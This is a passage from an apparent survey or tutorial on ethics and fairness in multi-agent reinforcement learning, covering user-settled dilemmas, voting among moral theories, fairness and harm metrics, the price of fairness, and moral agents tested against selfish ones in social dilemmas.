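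The small weights let the agent keep an action that improves a profile's lesser values without changing its main one. Suppose an action scores 0.8 on the main value and 0.3 on the other three, and a noisy version of it scores 0.8 and 0.4. The profile's total rises from 0.75 to 0.76, so the agent keeps the noisy version. If the other values had a weight of zero, the totals would be equal and the agent would discard the better action.

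After practice, the agent combines the actions from all its profiles and checks each situation for a dilemma. Chaput first defines a dilemma as a situation in which every action does worse than some other action on at least one value. With continuous scores, almost every situation would qualify. If one action scored 0.80 and 0.70 on two values and another scored 0.79 and 0.71, the agent would have to ask its user to choose, although hardly anyone would care about the difference. The method therefore lets users set ethical thresholds, the lowest scores they find acceptable. If some action meets all of them, the agent can act without asking.

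When no action is good enough, the agent shows the user the alternatives, remembers the choice, and applies it to later dilemmas in the same context, so that the user doesn't have to answer every hour. One user might put inclusiveness first in summer and affordability first in winter, when heating is expensive. Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin (2023), in *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, argue that preferences between actions are easier to understand than numerical weights. That seems right, since most people could choose between two plans for the evening but few could say whether they value their neighbours' comfort at 0.3 or 0.4.

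The method loses some of QSOM's ability to adapt, because after the practice period the agent stops learning new actions and scores and learns only its user's preferences. If all the agents practise together, they also learn their scores while every other agent is experimenting. Once they start following their users' preferences, the same action may have quite different effects, so a user could be choosing between outcomes that are no longer possible. Repeating the practice period from time to time would help, but residents would have to put up with the agents' experiments each time.

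Letting users settle dilemmas for their own agents also raises a moral problem, because their neighbours bear some of the consequences. If a resident always prefers affordability, the agent could end up respecting inclusiveness only when the two values don't conflict. Chaput similarly worries that users might set their preferences so that an agent ignores a moral value. To rule out serious harm, a designer would need to set a limit that no user's preference can override.

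### Voting among moral theories

Sometimes whole moral theories conflict, and nobody knows which one is right. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) give an agent several theories and a credence in each, which is the probability the designer assigns to that theory being correct. The credences add up to 1.

They illustrate the problem with a trolley that will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards two others or pushes one large man in front of it. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed. The deontological theory in this example counts only harm that the agent causes, and treats pushing as much worse than diverting. With X = 10, the scores are:

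| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 |

The obvious approach is to multiply each theory's score by its credence and add up the results, but the outcome depends on how each theory's scores are scaled, because the theories have no common unit. With equal credences, diverting comes out best, at −1.5. If the designer had measured utilitarian harm in units a hundredth of the size, the utilitarian scores would be −100, −200 and −1,000, and pushing would come out best, even though neither theory had changed.

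Ecoffet and Lehman therefore use voting to choose the agent's actions. In Nash voting, each theory has a budget of votes for each episode, and its credence determines how much its votes count. Each theory's voting policy is trained in competition with the others to get the outcomes that theory rates best. Because the policies learn to vote tactically, the action rated best by the theory with the higher credence always wins in this dilemma. The agent either pushes the man or does nothing, and never chooses the compromise.

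Variance voting prevents tactical voting. It rescales each theory's scores by how much they vary, then combines them, weighted by the credences. In a one-off version of the dilemma with equal credences, the combined scores are about −0.27 for pushing, 0.49 for diverting and −0.21 for doing nothing. The agent therefore chooses the compromise, diverting, and changing the units of either theory's scores doesn't affect that choice.

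With variance voting, an option that scores badly under every theory can still change the agent's choice. Suppose, in a simpler dilemma, that diverting the trolley harms one person, doing nothing harms ten, and utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6. Variance voting favours diverting. Now add a "doomsday" button that scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The button makes the utilitarian scores vary so much that the difference between harming one person and harming ten looks small. The combined score is now about 0.68 for diverting and 0.73 for doing nothing, so the agent lets the trolley hit ten people. In a shared food store, giving an agent the option of destroying all the food could similarly change how much it takes. Nash voting did not have this problem in the doomsday experiment.

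Ecoffet and Lehman also trained the voting policies over a wide range of credences, so a designer can change the credences later without retraining. This is an advantage over QSOM, whose agents have to relearn after each change, but the voting policies only work for theories included in the training.

All these experiments used small grids and one acting agent. Even so, Nash voting often failed to converge, because each moral theory's voting policy was trained against the others while they were also changing. Non-stationarity can therefore arise inside a single agent if policies for different moral theories compete to determine its actions.

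### Learning what groups of people value

Designers need some basis for choosing credences and thresholds. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) learn people's values by asking them which of two behaviours better respects each value and which they prefer overall.

The method assumes that people largely agree about what each value means but disagree about how much it matters. It learns one shared reward for each value, and then a set of weights for each group of people with similar priorities. If a group's combined reward for one behaviour is R and for another is R′, the model predicts that its members will prefer the first with probability

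p = e^R / (e^R + e^(R′))

A difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%. The algorithm repeatedly assigns each person to the group that best predicts their answers, then adjusts the rewards and weights to fit. Meanwhile, it trains a policy for each group, and people compare the behaviours that these policies produce.

In one experiment, a simulated firefighter had to balance professional practice against saving lives at any cost. The researchers simulated 15 people with five different sets of priorities. The method divided them into four or five groups and predicted 96.8% of their overall preferences in new comparisons. In a driving task with 28 simulated people and 14 sets of priorities, it used four to six groups and predicted 90.8%.

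The follow-up questions were essential. An earlier version without them still predicted 91.5% of preferences in the firefighter task, but its policies covered none of the range of good trade-offs between the two values, by the researchers' measure. A model can thus predict well which of two existing behaviours people prefer and still be a poor guide to new behaviour.

The results depend on simulated people whose priorities fit the model exactly, because the researchers generated their preferences from fixed weights. Real people may change their priorities with the situation, which Chaput's method allows for. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest studying value systems that depend on context.

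Grouping people also doesn't settle conflicts between the groups. If half the households in a neighbourhood put equality first and half put their own comfort first, giving each half its preferred policy would let the second half take more energy. The neighbourhood would still need a shared rule about harm or fairness. Voting could combine the groups' priorities into one policy for everyone, with each group weighted by its size instead of by a credence, but small groups might then lose every important decision.

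### Signs that training has gone wrong

The score can rise while comfort falls, as in the neighbourhood that consumes nothing. Designers can catch this by plotting comfort and each moral reward separately throughout training. If restraint improves while comfort falls in months when energy is plentiful, the agents have probably learned to avoid penalties by going without energy.

Cycling is harder to spot because the agents' average reward can stay flat, as if they had finished learning, while their actions keep alternating. Suppose two offices can charge their batteries at 3 a.m. or 4 a.m., and each does badly if both choose the same hour. After both choose 3 a.m., each learns that 4 a.m. would have been better and switches. The next night both switch back. Some randomness can break the cycle, because one office may stay put while the other moves. A designer can check for cycling by freezing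 every agent's policy except one and letting that agent keep learning. If it soon does much better, the group had not reached a Nash equilibrium.

Sometimes the group does settle, but only one agent makes a sacrifice. Suppose ten households must cut their total consumption by as much as one household uses. If one learns early to consume nothing, the overuse disappears, and the other nine never get a penalty that would teach them to cut back. The household that consumes nothing gets a penalty whenever it tries to take its share again. Average comfort can still be as high as 0.9, and the smart grid's equity figure is also 0.9, although one household has no heating.

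Retraining with different random starts helps to show why one household lost out. If a different household loses out each time, the burden probably falls on whichever agent learns restraint first, and taking turns may solve the problem. If the same household loses out every time, the cause is more likely to be its need, its size or the reward.

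## Measuring harm, unmet need and the cost of fairness

A group of agents can earn high rewards and still leave someone without heat. To judge whether training worked, an evaluator has to measure what happened to each agent separately from the rewards that trained it. These six measures are a reasonable minimum:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Share of needs met | Add up what the agents received, counting each only up to its need, and divide by their total need | Who goes short |
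| Worst-off agent's result | Find the lowest share of need met by any agent | How everyone else fared |
| Inequality | Use the Gini or Hoover index | Whether anyone has enough |
| Total | Add up the agents' consumption or comfort | Who got it |
| State of the resource | Record how much is left at the end and whether it can regrow | How the agents fared |
| Harm | Add up each agent's losses against a stated baseline | Needs that nobody caused |

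The share of needs met is Σ min(xᵢ, nᵢ) / Σ nᵢ, where xᵢ is what agent i received and nᵢ is its need. Taking the minimum stops one agent's surplus from offsetting another's shortage.

Suppose three households share 24 units of energy under two different policies:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Units received | 4, 10, 10 | 6, 6, 12 |
| Average | 8 | 8 |
| Gini index | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Hoover index | 0.17 | 0.17 |
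| Unmet need if each household needs 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Unmet need if each household needs 10 | 6 | 8 |

The average and both inequality indices are the same for the two policies, but if each household needs 6 units, only Policy 2 meets every need. If each needs 10, Policy 1 leaves less unmet need than Policy 2 and satisfies two households instead of one, but its worst-off household gets 4 units instead of 6. In that case, choosing between the policies requires a principle of fairness, so an evaluator should report both the unmet need and the lowest result.

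Measuring harm against an equal share would not distinguish between these policies either. An equal share is 8 units, and the households below it are 4 units short in total under both policies. That shortfall is 17% of the 24 units, which is the same as the Hoover index.

A simulation allows a more informative baseline, because the evaluator can run the same day twice and make one agent follow a default policy in the second run, such as never taking more than it needs. The harm that agent caused is the sum of the other agents' losses in the first run compared with the second, with gains counted as zero. Both runs use the same weather and random numbers, so that losses due to chance aren't counted as harm. Repeating this for every agent shows which ones do the most harm.

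The state of the resource matters most at the end of a run. When a run in an apple field ends after 1,000 steps, agents that strip the trees just before the end collect more apples than agents that leave enough for the trees to regrow. Letting the trained agents continue for another 1,000 steps would show how stripping the trees affects later harvests.

### Runs in which someone goes without

Researchers usually average their results over many runs, which can hide the runs where a need goes unmet. Suppose a household needs 9 units of energy a day. A policy that delivers 9 in every run has the same average as one that delivers 10 in nine runs out of ten and none in the tenth.

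Averaging across runs can also hide inequality. Suppose that in each run one of three households, chosen at random, gets nothing and the other two get 12 units each. Over many runs each household averages about 8 units, so the Gini index of their averages is close to 0, although the index within each run is 0.33. An evaluator should therefore calculate the measures for each run, then report their average and how they vary between runs.

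Singh and colleagues argue that good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another, and that both training and evaluation should reflect this. Their approach therefore scores each episode before averaging, whereas the usual approach averages the episodes first and scores the result. If G is everything that happened in an episode, E is the average over episodes, and u is the designer's formula for scoring an outcome, their approach maximises E[u(G)] rather than u(E[G]).

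For an agent allowed one violation per episode, their formula is roughly

u = g(v) × R − v

where R is the game score, v is the number of violations, and g is close to 1 for up to one violation and close to 0 for more. With a game score of 35, an episode with one violation is worth about 34, and an episode with two is worth about −2. A good episode elsewhere can't restore the lost credit.

To compare training methods, Singh and colleagues removed all penalties after training, let the agents play about 2,400 episodes per method, and counted every violation. The table covers the task in which killing a harmless animal was a violation, and compares agents with similar average scores.

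| Training method | Average game score | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The agent with a limit in each episode could also observe its running score and violations. Singh and colleagues gave a weighted-sum agent the same information, and it still behaved like other weighted-sum agents, so the training objective probably explains the difference. The agent with the limit still killed an animal in about half of its episodes, because one killing was within its limit.

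In a second task, each unit of wood the agent cut beyond the first eight was a violation. The agent with the limit averaged 1.14 violations in its worst tenth of episodes, compared with 3.73 for the agent with the Lagrange multiplier, but it exceeded one violation in 10% of its episodes. If those episodes had been spread evenly over the three training runs, the worst tenth would have averaged at least 2. The two figures are consistent only if most of those episodes came from one training run, so the average over runs understates how badly the agent did in that run.

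Avoiding nearly all killings lowered every method's score by 5 to 6 points, from 37 without restrictions. When one killing per episode was allowed, the score was 2.9 points below 37 with the new formula and 2.7 below with the multiplier, a difference well within the margin of error. Protection against bad episodes therefore caused no measurable further loss in this game. The evidence comes from a single learning agent and three training runs per setting, so it doesn't show how easily a group could keep everyone's unmet need low in every run.

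Averages are the right measure for some goals. If a neighbourhood has a yearly limit on what it buys from the national grid, buying less in one week makes up for buying more in another. Averages don't suit a goal such as keeping a household warm, because a warm week does not make up for a week without heating.

### The price of fairness

Protecting the worst-off may reduce the total. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, measure this loss as a share of the largest possible total:

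price of fairness = (largest total − total under the fair division) / largest total

For households A and B from the earlier example, the largest total comfort is 20. Proportional fairness gives a total of 15, so its price of fairness is 5/20, or 25%. Maximin gives 13.33, so its price of fairness is 6.67/20, or 33%.

Bertsimas and colleagues also proved how high the price can go when each of n agents could reach the same maximum if it had priority over all the others. The limits are

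proportional fairness: 1 − (2√n − 1)/n

maximin: 1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

| Number of agents | Highest price of proportional fairness | Highest price of maximin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 25.0% |
| 26 | 64.6% | 85.7% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 96.1% |

Fairness reduces the total benefit only slightly for two agents, but in the worst case a large group loses nearly all of it. The loss grows when serving one agent means taking from many. For example, suppose a communication network has two links that can each carry 1 unit of data. One user needs only the first link, another needs only the second, and a third needs both. The largest total is 2, with nothing for the third user, because each unit for that user takes a unit from both of the others. Maximin gives everyone 0.5, for a total of 1.5. This is 25% below the largest total, the biggest loss possible for three agents. Proportional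 fairness gives the third user 0.33 and the others 0.67 each, a loss of 17%.

These limits are worst cases, and for proportional fairness they are slightly too high for most group sizes. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) lowers the limit for two agents from 8.6% to 6.7%.

Households A and B exceed both limits because the limits hold only when agents have equal maximums. With all the energy, A could reach a comfort of 20 but B only 10. A designer could rescale both households' comfort to run from 0 to 1, but then every division would have the same total, and fairness would appear achievable without lowering the total. According to *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, rescaling is harmless when the numbers only represent each agent's preferences, but not when they can be compared between agents, like years of life, minutes of delay or money. The paper also shows that the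 worst-case price of fairness rises as the maximums become more unequal, and is highest when one agent's maximum is far above everyone else's.

The smart grid's comfort score has a maximum of 1 for every building, which helps meet the first condition for the limits. The second condition is that the set of possible outcomes must be convex, meaning that if the group can reach two outcomes, it can also reach any mixture of them. S-shaped comfort curves can break this condition. In the earlier illustration of a severe shortage, two households had a total comfort of 0.54 under an equal split and 0.96 if one took everything. The equal split is both the maximin and the proportionally fair choice there, and its price of fairness is 44%, four times the limit for maximin. Bertsimas and colleagues warn that without convexity the price has no useful upper limit.

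The price of fairness also depends on how the designer describes needs. If household A has no use for more than 4 units, the largest total comfort is 14, with 8 for A and 6 for B. That division is also proportionally fair, so the price of proportional fairness falls from 25% to zero. Maximin still gives a total of 13.33, but its price falls from 33% to 5%. The original prices were higher largely because they credited A with comfort from units it did not need.

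### Fairness added after training

Applied simulations offer some evidence of the cost of fairness in practice. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* introduces GIFF, a method that makes allocations fairer without retraining the agents. Each agent supplies a Q-value for each action, which estimates the action's long-term value. GIFF adjusts these values to favour actions that make the overall allocation fairer, and a central program then chooses the best combination of actions that the available resources allow. A parameter β, between 0 and 1, sets how much fairness counts.

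One test of GIFF used real requests for shared rides in Manhattan between 8 a.m. and noon, with 1,000 simulated vehicles. Fairness to passengers meant that the chance of getting a ride varied little between routes, and fairness to drivers meant that they made similar numbers of trips. GIFF offered a better trade-off between fairness to drivers and the share of requests served than an earlier method designed specifically for ridesharing. With a high fairness weight, one version of the earlier method made the number of trips per driver more unequal than it was with no adjustment, so a designer can't assume that a larger weight gives a fairer result. The paper plots the loss of service but doesn't give it as a percentage.

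In another test, the program assigned 13,940 households at risk of homelessness to emergency shelter, transitional housing, rapid rehousing or preventive help, each with a fixed number of places. A statistical model had estimated every household's chance of becoming homeless again under each option. The researchers repeated the experiment 38 times, each time dividing the households by a different feature, such as race, family size or disability, and trying to equalise the average risk between the groups.

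Here the price of fairness is the total risk with the adjustment divided by the total risk without it, so 1.05 means 5% more expected returns to homelessness. For 90% of the features, GIFF could reduce the Gini index between groups by 60%. The paper compares methods at different limits on the price of fairness but doesn't give a single price for the 60% reduction. The number of places never changed, so giving one household a better place meant giving another household a different one. The method could also equalise the average risk for large and small families while leaving some families in both groups at very high risk.

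The clearest figures come from the third test, in which four agents compete for one job over 100 steps. Whoever holds the job earns 1 point per step, but nobody earns anything during a handover.

| Arrangement | Total | Result for each agent | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent keeps the job | 100 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | – |
| Agents hand over constantly | 50 | 12.5 on average | 50% |
| Each agent has one long turn | 96 | 24 | 4% |

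Equality reduces performance by 50% or 4%, depending on how the agents take turns. GIFF came close to the best arrangement after the researchers searched over β and a second setting that controls a correction for agents that are already well off.

The correction compares the fairness gain from giving the job to one agent with the average gain from giving it to the others. Suppose fairness is the sum of the logarithms of the agents' earnings. If one agent has 30 points and the other three have 10 each, another point for the first agent raises the sum by log(31/30), or about 0.03, while a point for one of the others raises it by log(11/10), or about 0.10. GIFF therefore lowers the job's value for the agent with 30 points. Without the correction, no agent would ever give up the job, because holding it always produces some fairness gain and giving it up produces none.

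The arrangement with long turns also depends on the agents being able to wait, because the last one earns nothing for about 75 steps. That may be acceptable for wages over a season, but if the agents were taking turns at a food store, the last one might starve before its turn. Measuring only total earnings at step 100 would show perfect equality in both cases.

### Efficiency, comfort and fairness in a decentralised system

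GIFF needs a central program that knows what each agent has received. Nikolić, Zuziak and Pournaras (2026), in *The Optimization Trilemma*, studied groups that coordinate without one. Their method is an optimisation procedure, not reinforcement learning. Each agent has a short list of plans, such as different schedules for using energy, and selects the one that minimises

γ × inefficiency + β × average discomfort + α × unfairness

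The weights add up to 1. Inefficiency measures how uneven the group's combined demand is, and unfairness is the standard deviation of the agents' discomfort.

Agents form a tree and pass information up and down it. To calculate unfairness, they need only the number of agents, N, the sum of their discomforts, k, and the sum of the squares, K:

unfairness = √(K/N − (k/N)²)

If three households have discomforts of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, then k is 1.5, K is 1.01 and unfairness is about 0.29. The household at the top of the tree can calculate the unfairness without a list of everyone's discomfort. Privacy is still incomplete, because a household at the bottom of the tree has to send its own discomfort value to the household above it.

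Nikolić and colleagues tried 5,151 combinations of weights on simulated energy use, records of bicycle trips and artificial data, with 1,000 agents in each case. The groups settled on their plans within 35 rounds. Discomfort was much more even between agents when only fairness counted than when only efficiency did. The researchers report that the groups still kept a significant part of the efficiency when only fairness counted, but they don't express the loss as a percentage, so the study doesn't establish how much efficiency was given up for fairness.

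It is also unclear where the method helped most. The results section reports that unfairness fell sharply for energy use but had little room to fall for bicycles, where discomfort was already fairly even. But the conclusion gives bicycles as the prominent example of a few people carrying most of the burden.

Fairness in the energy data is also hard to interpret because unfairness, measured as the standard deviation of discomfort, can fall when some households become less comfortable. Each household's preferred plan is its original pattern of use, which has a discomfort of 0. The researchers rearranged that pattern to create nine alternatives, and even the mildest has a discomfort of 0.93. If half the households keep their original plans and half accept the mildest change, average discomfort and unfairness are both 0.47. If the remaining households also accept the mildest change, unfairness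 falls to zero, but average discomfort doubles and nobody is more comfortable. A low standard deviation therefore needs to be reported together with average discomfort.

Agents can also consider fairness while they negotiate. In *Enabling Moral Agency in Distributed Energy Management*, Stomberg and Tröschel (2024) added an ethics score to WINZENT, a system in which agents negotiate over the supply of power. In a simulated future power network modelled on the German city of Bremerhaven, the agents could take account of goodness and fairness in their decisions, and Stomberg and Tröschel report no effect on the system's overall efficiency or effectiveness.

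That is plausible if many agreements balance supply and demand equally well, because the agents can then use the score to choose between them without making the total worse. Some customers may still be worse off under a different agreement, and an unchanged total can't show who they are or whether their needs are still met.

### When fairness is free

Fairness doesn't reduce the total benefit when a division with the largest total is also fair. If there is enough energy to meet every need, and no benefit from having more, meeting every need is fair and gives the largest total. Even when energy is scarce, the two aims don't always conflict. When two identical households are short of energy and each further unit helps a little less, as with the squared penalties described earlier, an equal split gives the largest total.

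A fair rule can raise the group's total if self-interested agents would otherwise deplete a shared resource. In Perolat and colleagues' apple field, selfish agents stripped the trees. A rule that made them leave some apples for regrowth could have given every agent more. Woodgate and colleagues' RAWL·E agents also had a higher total well-being than ordinary agents (59.8 against 51.5).

If the ordinary agents are the reference, the price of fairness in that experiment would be −16%. Under Bertsimas and colleagues' definition it can't be negative, because their reference is the largest achievable total. Researchers who train agents rarely know that total, so they often compare one trained group with another. A negative price may then mean that fairness prevented waste, or only that the other group learned badly. For example, in Xu and colleagues' Cleanup experiment, the agents trained to maximise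 the total did worse than the fair ones because they had not found their best policy, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much fairness reduces the total. Researchers should therefore state which total they used as the reference.

Fairness must reduce the total benefit when the resource is scarce and the agents who need it most gain least from each unit, as with B's draughty house. The loss can be extreme when a need is all or nothing. In the earlier case, two households each need 10 units to survive but have only 16 between them. An equal split saves neither, while giving 10 units to one saves it. If the total is the number of survivors, the price of an equal split is 100%. Tossing a coin to decide who gets 10 units would give both households the same chance and still save one. Over many runs their average results would look equal, although one household would die in every run.

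## Testing the agents among selfish ones

An agent can do well on all of these measures among agents trained like itself but fail to meet its own needs among selfish ones. A restrained agent leaves part of the resource for later or for others, and a selfish agent can take that part too.

In this example, two boats fish the same bay. Every season, each boat either holds back (cooperates) or takes all it can (defects). The table gives the first boat's catch.

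| First boat | Second boat cooperates | Second boat defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 | 1 |
| Defects | 4 | 2 |

Over ten seasons, two restrained boats land 30 each, and two selfish boats land 20 each. If a restrained boat shares the bay with a selfish one, it lands only 10 and the selfish one lands 40. The restrained boat would land 20 if it were selfish too. But the mixed pair lands 50 in total, compared with 40 for two selfish boats, so an agent that cares only about the total has a reason to let its neighbour exploit it.

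### Four moral rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used these payoffs in one of three games between pairs of learning agents. The selfish agent learned from its own payoff, R_M. The moral agents learned from one of these rewards instead, where R_O is the partner's payoff:

- Utilitarian: R_M + R_O
- Deontological: −ξ for defecting if the partner cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise
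- Equality: 1 − |R_M − R_O| / (R_M + R_O)
- Kindness: ξ for cooperating, and 0 otherwise

The researchers set ξ to 5, the largest payoff in any of the games. The rewards in the fishing game are shown below. In the deontological row, the partner is assumed to always make the same move.

| Agent | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
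| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Deontological | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Against a partner that always defects, the utilitarian agent earns a reward of 5 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, because its own loss of 1 from cooperating is smaller than its partner's gain of 2. The kindness agent earns 5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Only the equality agent does better by defecting, but it earns the same reward whether both agents defect or both cooperate.

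The agents learned by Q-learning over 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated each pairing 100 times. The first game was the prisoner's dilemma, with the fishing payoffs. In the volunteer's dilemma, both agents do worst if neither cooperates. In the stag hunt, an agent does best by cooperating if its partner does too, but gets a low payoff if it cooperates and its partner defects. In the table, "moral partner" means a utilitarian, deontological or kindness agent.

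| | Prisoner's dilemma | Volunteer's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff when both cooperate | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Payoffs when one cooperates (cooperator, defector) | 1, 4 | 2, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Payoff when both defect | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Selfish agent exploited a moral partner | 100% of runs | 56–57% | up to 43% |
| Selfish agent and moral partner both cooperated | 0% | over 40% | over 55% |
| Two equality agents both defected | 50% | 40% | 48% |

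Any two of the three moral partners cooperated with each other in every run of every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equality agent avoided exploitation by a selfish agent because both defected every time. The equality agent also exploited the moral partners in 15–20% of runs, but Tennant and colleagues found that with longer training it slowly learned to cooperate.

The figures for the other two games are harder to interpret. In the volunteer's dilemma, defecting against a reliable cooperator earns a reward of 5 instead of 4, so a selfish agent that had finished learning would exploit its moral partner every time. In the stag hunt, defecting earns 4 instead of 5, so such an agent would never defect. The selfish agents had probably not found their best replies in many runs, which made them look less harmful than fully trained agents would be in the volunteer's dilemma and more harmful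 in the stag hunt.

### The missing individual reward

These moral agents were still learning while their partners exploited them, so they could have changed their behaviour, but their rewards gave them no reason to. Of the four rewards, only the utilitarian one depends directly on how much the agent itself receives. The other three either don't depend on that amount or depend only on how it compares with the partner's.

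The deontological agent let selfish agents exploit it in every run of the prisoner's dilemma, even though its norm doesn't forbid defecting against a defector. After an opponent defects, the agent's reward is 0 whatever it does. Since all its estimates started at 0, the estimates for cooperating and defecting would have stayed equal in that situation. Its continued cooperation may therefore come from how the program breaks ties.

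Adding the agent's own payoff to its reward would change this. If the reward were R_M plus w times the deontological penalty, the agent would earn 2 by defecting against a constant defector and 1 by cooperating, so it would defect to protect itself. Against a constant cooperator, it would earn 4 − 5w by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so it would cooperate for any w above 0.2. Tennant and colleagues suggest mixing selfish and moral rewards as future work.

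An agent that mixed two moral rewards, giving equal weight to equality and kindness, behaved like the kindness agent, and selfish agents exploited it just as easily. It became more defensive only when equality had a very high weight.

### Choosing partners

An agent that can choose its partners may be able to avoid selfish ones. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) gave agents this choice and rewarded them only with the payoffs of the dilemma. Even selfish agents then learned to cooperate, because cooperators attracted more partners.

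Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, tested whether this also works when agents have different values. They used nine types: the selfish agent, the four moral agents and an antisocial opposite of each moral agent. For example, the anti-utilitarian agent tries to minimise the total payoff, and the aggressive agent earns a reward for defecting. Each population had 16 agents, eight of one type and one of each other type.

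In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the others' last moves, chose a partner and played one round of a prisoner's dilemma. If both agents cooperated, they got 3 points each, and if both defected, they got 1 each. If only one defected, it got 4 and the other got 0.

Cooperation was highest, at around 70%, in populations where most agents were utilitarian or kind. Selfish agents still mostly defected in nearly every population. With a utilitarian majority, they cooperated more at first, but their cooperation rate fell to about 10% in the second half of training. With an equality majority, however, the selfish agent learned to cooperate in nearly 40% of its games. This is probably because equality agents gain by matching their partners' moves, so defecting against them often leads to a payoff of 1 instead of 4.

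However, that population was not especially fair. Much of its equality came from mutual defection, and the equality agents cooperated only about 40% of the time. The selfish agent's cooperation rate is an average over 20 runs, so the agent might have cooperated often in some runs and hardly at all in others.

When deontological agents were in the majority, they preferred to cooperate with anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, who repeatedly exploited them. Tennant and colleagues attribute this preference to the agents' norm against defecting on cooperators, which an agent can't break if it never meets a cooperator.

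Even a deontological agent that has learned to cooperate has an incentive to choose defectors as partners. Agents in the study moved at random 5% of the time, and half of those moves were defections. With a penalty of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, the agent loses an average of 0.125 points per game if it chooses a cooperative partner, and nothing if it chooses a defector. If the agent also valued its own payoff, it would gain about 3 points from a cooperative partner and at most about 1 from a defector, a difference that would easily outweigh the average penalty.

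Deontological agents earned the lowest game payoffs of any type but often scored highly on their own moral reward, so an evaluator who looked only at the moral reward would have called them a success. Where selfish agents were in the majority, most other types chose them about as often as they chose other agents.

Agents can also choose partners only when they have alternatives. Households that rely on the same local heating plant can't choose which neighbours use it, and excluding a greedy household could leave that household without heat.

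Unconditional cooperators don't always fare badly. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) simulated small societies of agents run by language models. Agents that cooperated with everyone survived in all four runs in which moral types were hidden, but in only two of the four runs in which resources were scarce.

### Restraint that only looks like a rule

Agents can also learn to leave others' resources alone without a norm against taking them. Shiravand and André (2024) studied this in *Human-Like Moral Decisions by Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using the Producer-Scrounger Game. In each round, one randomly chosen agent decides whether to produce a resource, and the other decides whether to take it.

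These illustrative payoffs have the same structure as the game:

| Outcome | Producer | Scrounger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing produced | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Produced and left alone | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Produced and taken | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A selfish scrounger takes whatever it finds, so a selfish producer stops producing. This happened in the simulations when both agents were selfish. When both learned from the total payoff, the producer produced and the scrounger took.

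One case paired a selfish producer with a scrounger that learned from the total payoff. When the agents learned only from each round's immediate result, production stopped. When they also gave their earlier decisions as scroungers some credit or blame for later payoffs, the producer usually produced and the scrounger left the resource alone.

Consequences can explain this behavior, even though it looks like respect for property. In the illustration, taking raises the total from 3 to 4 once, but if the producer then gives up, the total falls to 2 in later rounds. A scrounger that learns this has a reason to hold back only while its restraint keeps the producer working. It would have no such reason with a stranger it will never meet again, but an agent with a norm against taking would still hold back.

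In a second experiment, selfish agents learned the value of whole strategies, such as "produce as producer, take as scrounger", instead of single actions. After each round, an agent updated its value for the strategy the two agents had jointly played. These agents reached whichever outcome had the largest total payoff, even though neither saw the other's payoff. Each was in effect learning what happens when everyone follows the same strategy. This works well if both agents learn this way, but the experiment did not pair them with an ordinary selfish learner, which could take without producing.

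### Cooperating on conditions

A more direct defence is to cooperate only with agents that also cooperate. Tit for tat, the simplest version, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. In the fishing game, against a boat that always defects, it lands 19 over ten seasons, while a boat that always cooperates lands 10. The defector lands 22 against tit for tat, but could have landed 30 by cooperating.

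A selfish partner that cares enough about the future has a reason to cooperate with tit for tat. With a discount factor of γ, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ) and defecting forever is worth 4 + 2γ/(1 − γ), so cooperating is at least as good when γ is 0.5 or more.

However, if one of two tit-for-tat boats defects by accident, the two take turns exploiting each other, and each averages 2.5 instead of 3 until another mistake breaks the pattern. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, therefore designed agents that begin by cooperating, respond to exploitation and then try to return to cooperation. They report that such agents can maintain cooperation in Markov games, where cooperating takes a series of actions rather than a single move labelled "cooperate".

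Retaliation works less well in larger groups. In the earlier example of ten boats, each extra crate reduces every boat's future catches by 0.3. A boat that takes an extra crate to punish one greedy neighbour reduces that neighbour's future catches by 0.3 and those of the eight innocent boats by a total of 2.4.

### Larger resource games

Recent experiments confirm that the temptation to exploit others exists in larger groups. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) measured it in two games with five agents, all played by a language model, by varying how many agents cooperated. In the harvest game, an agent got more reward by defecting, however many of the others cooperated. In the clean-up game, an agent got more reward by defecting when the other four cooperated, but a lone cooperator got more than an agent in a group where nobody cleaned.

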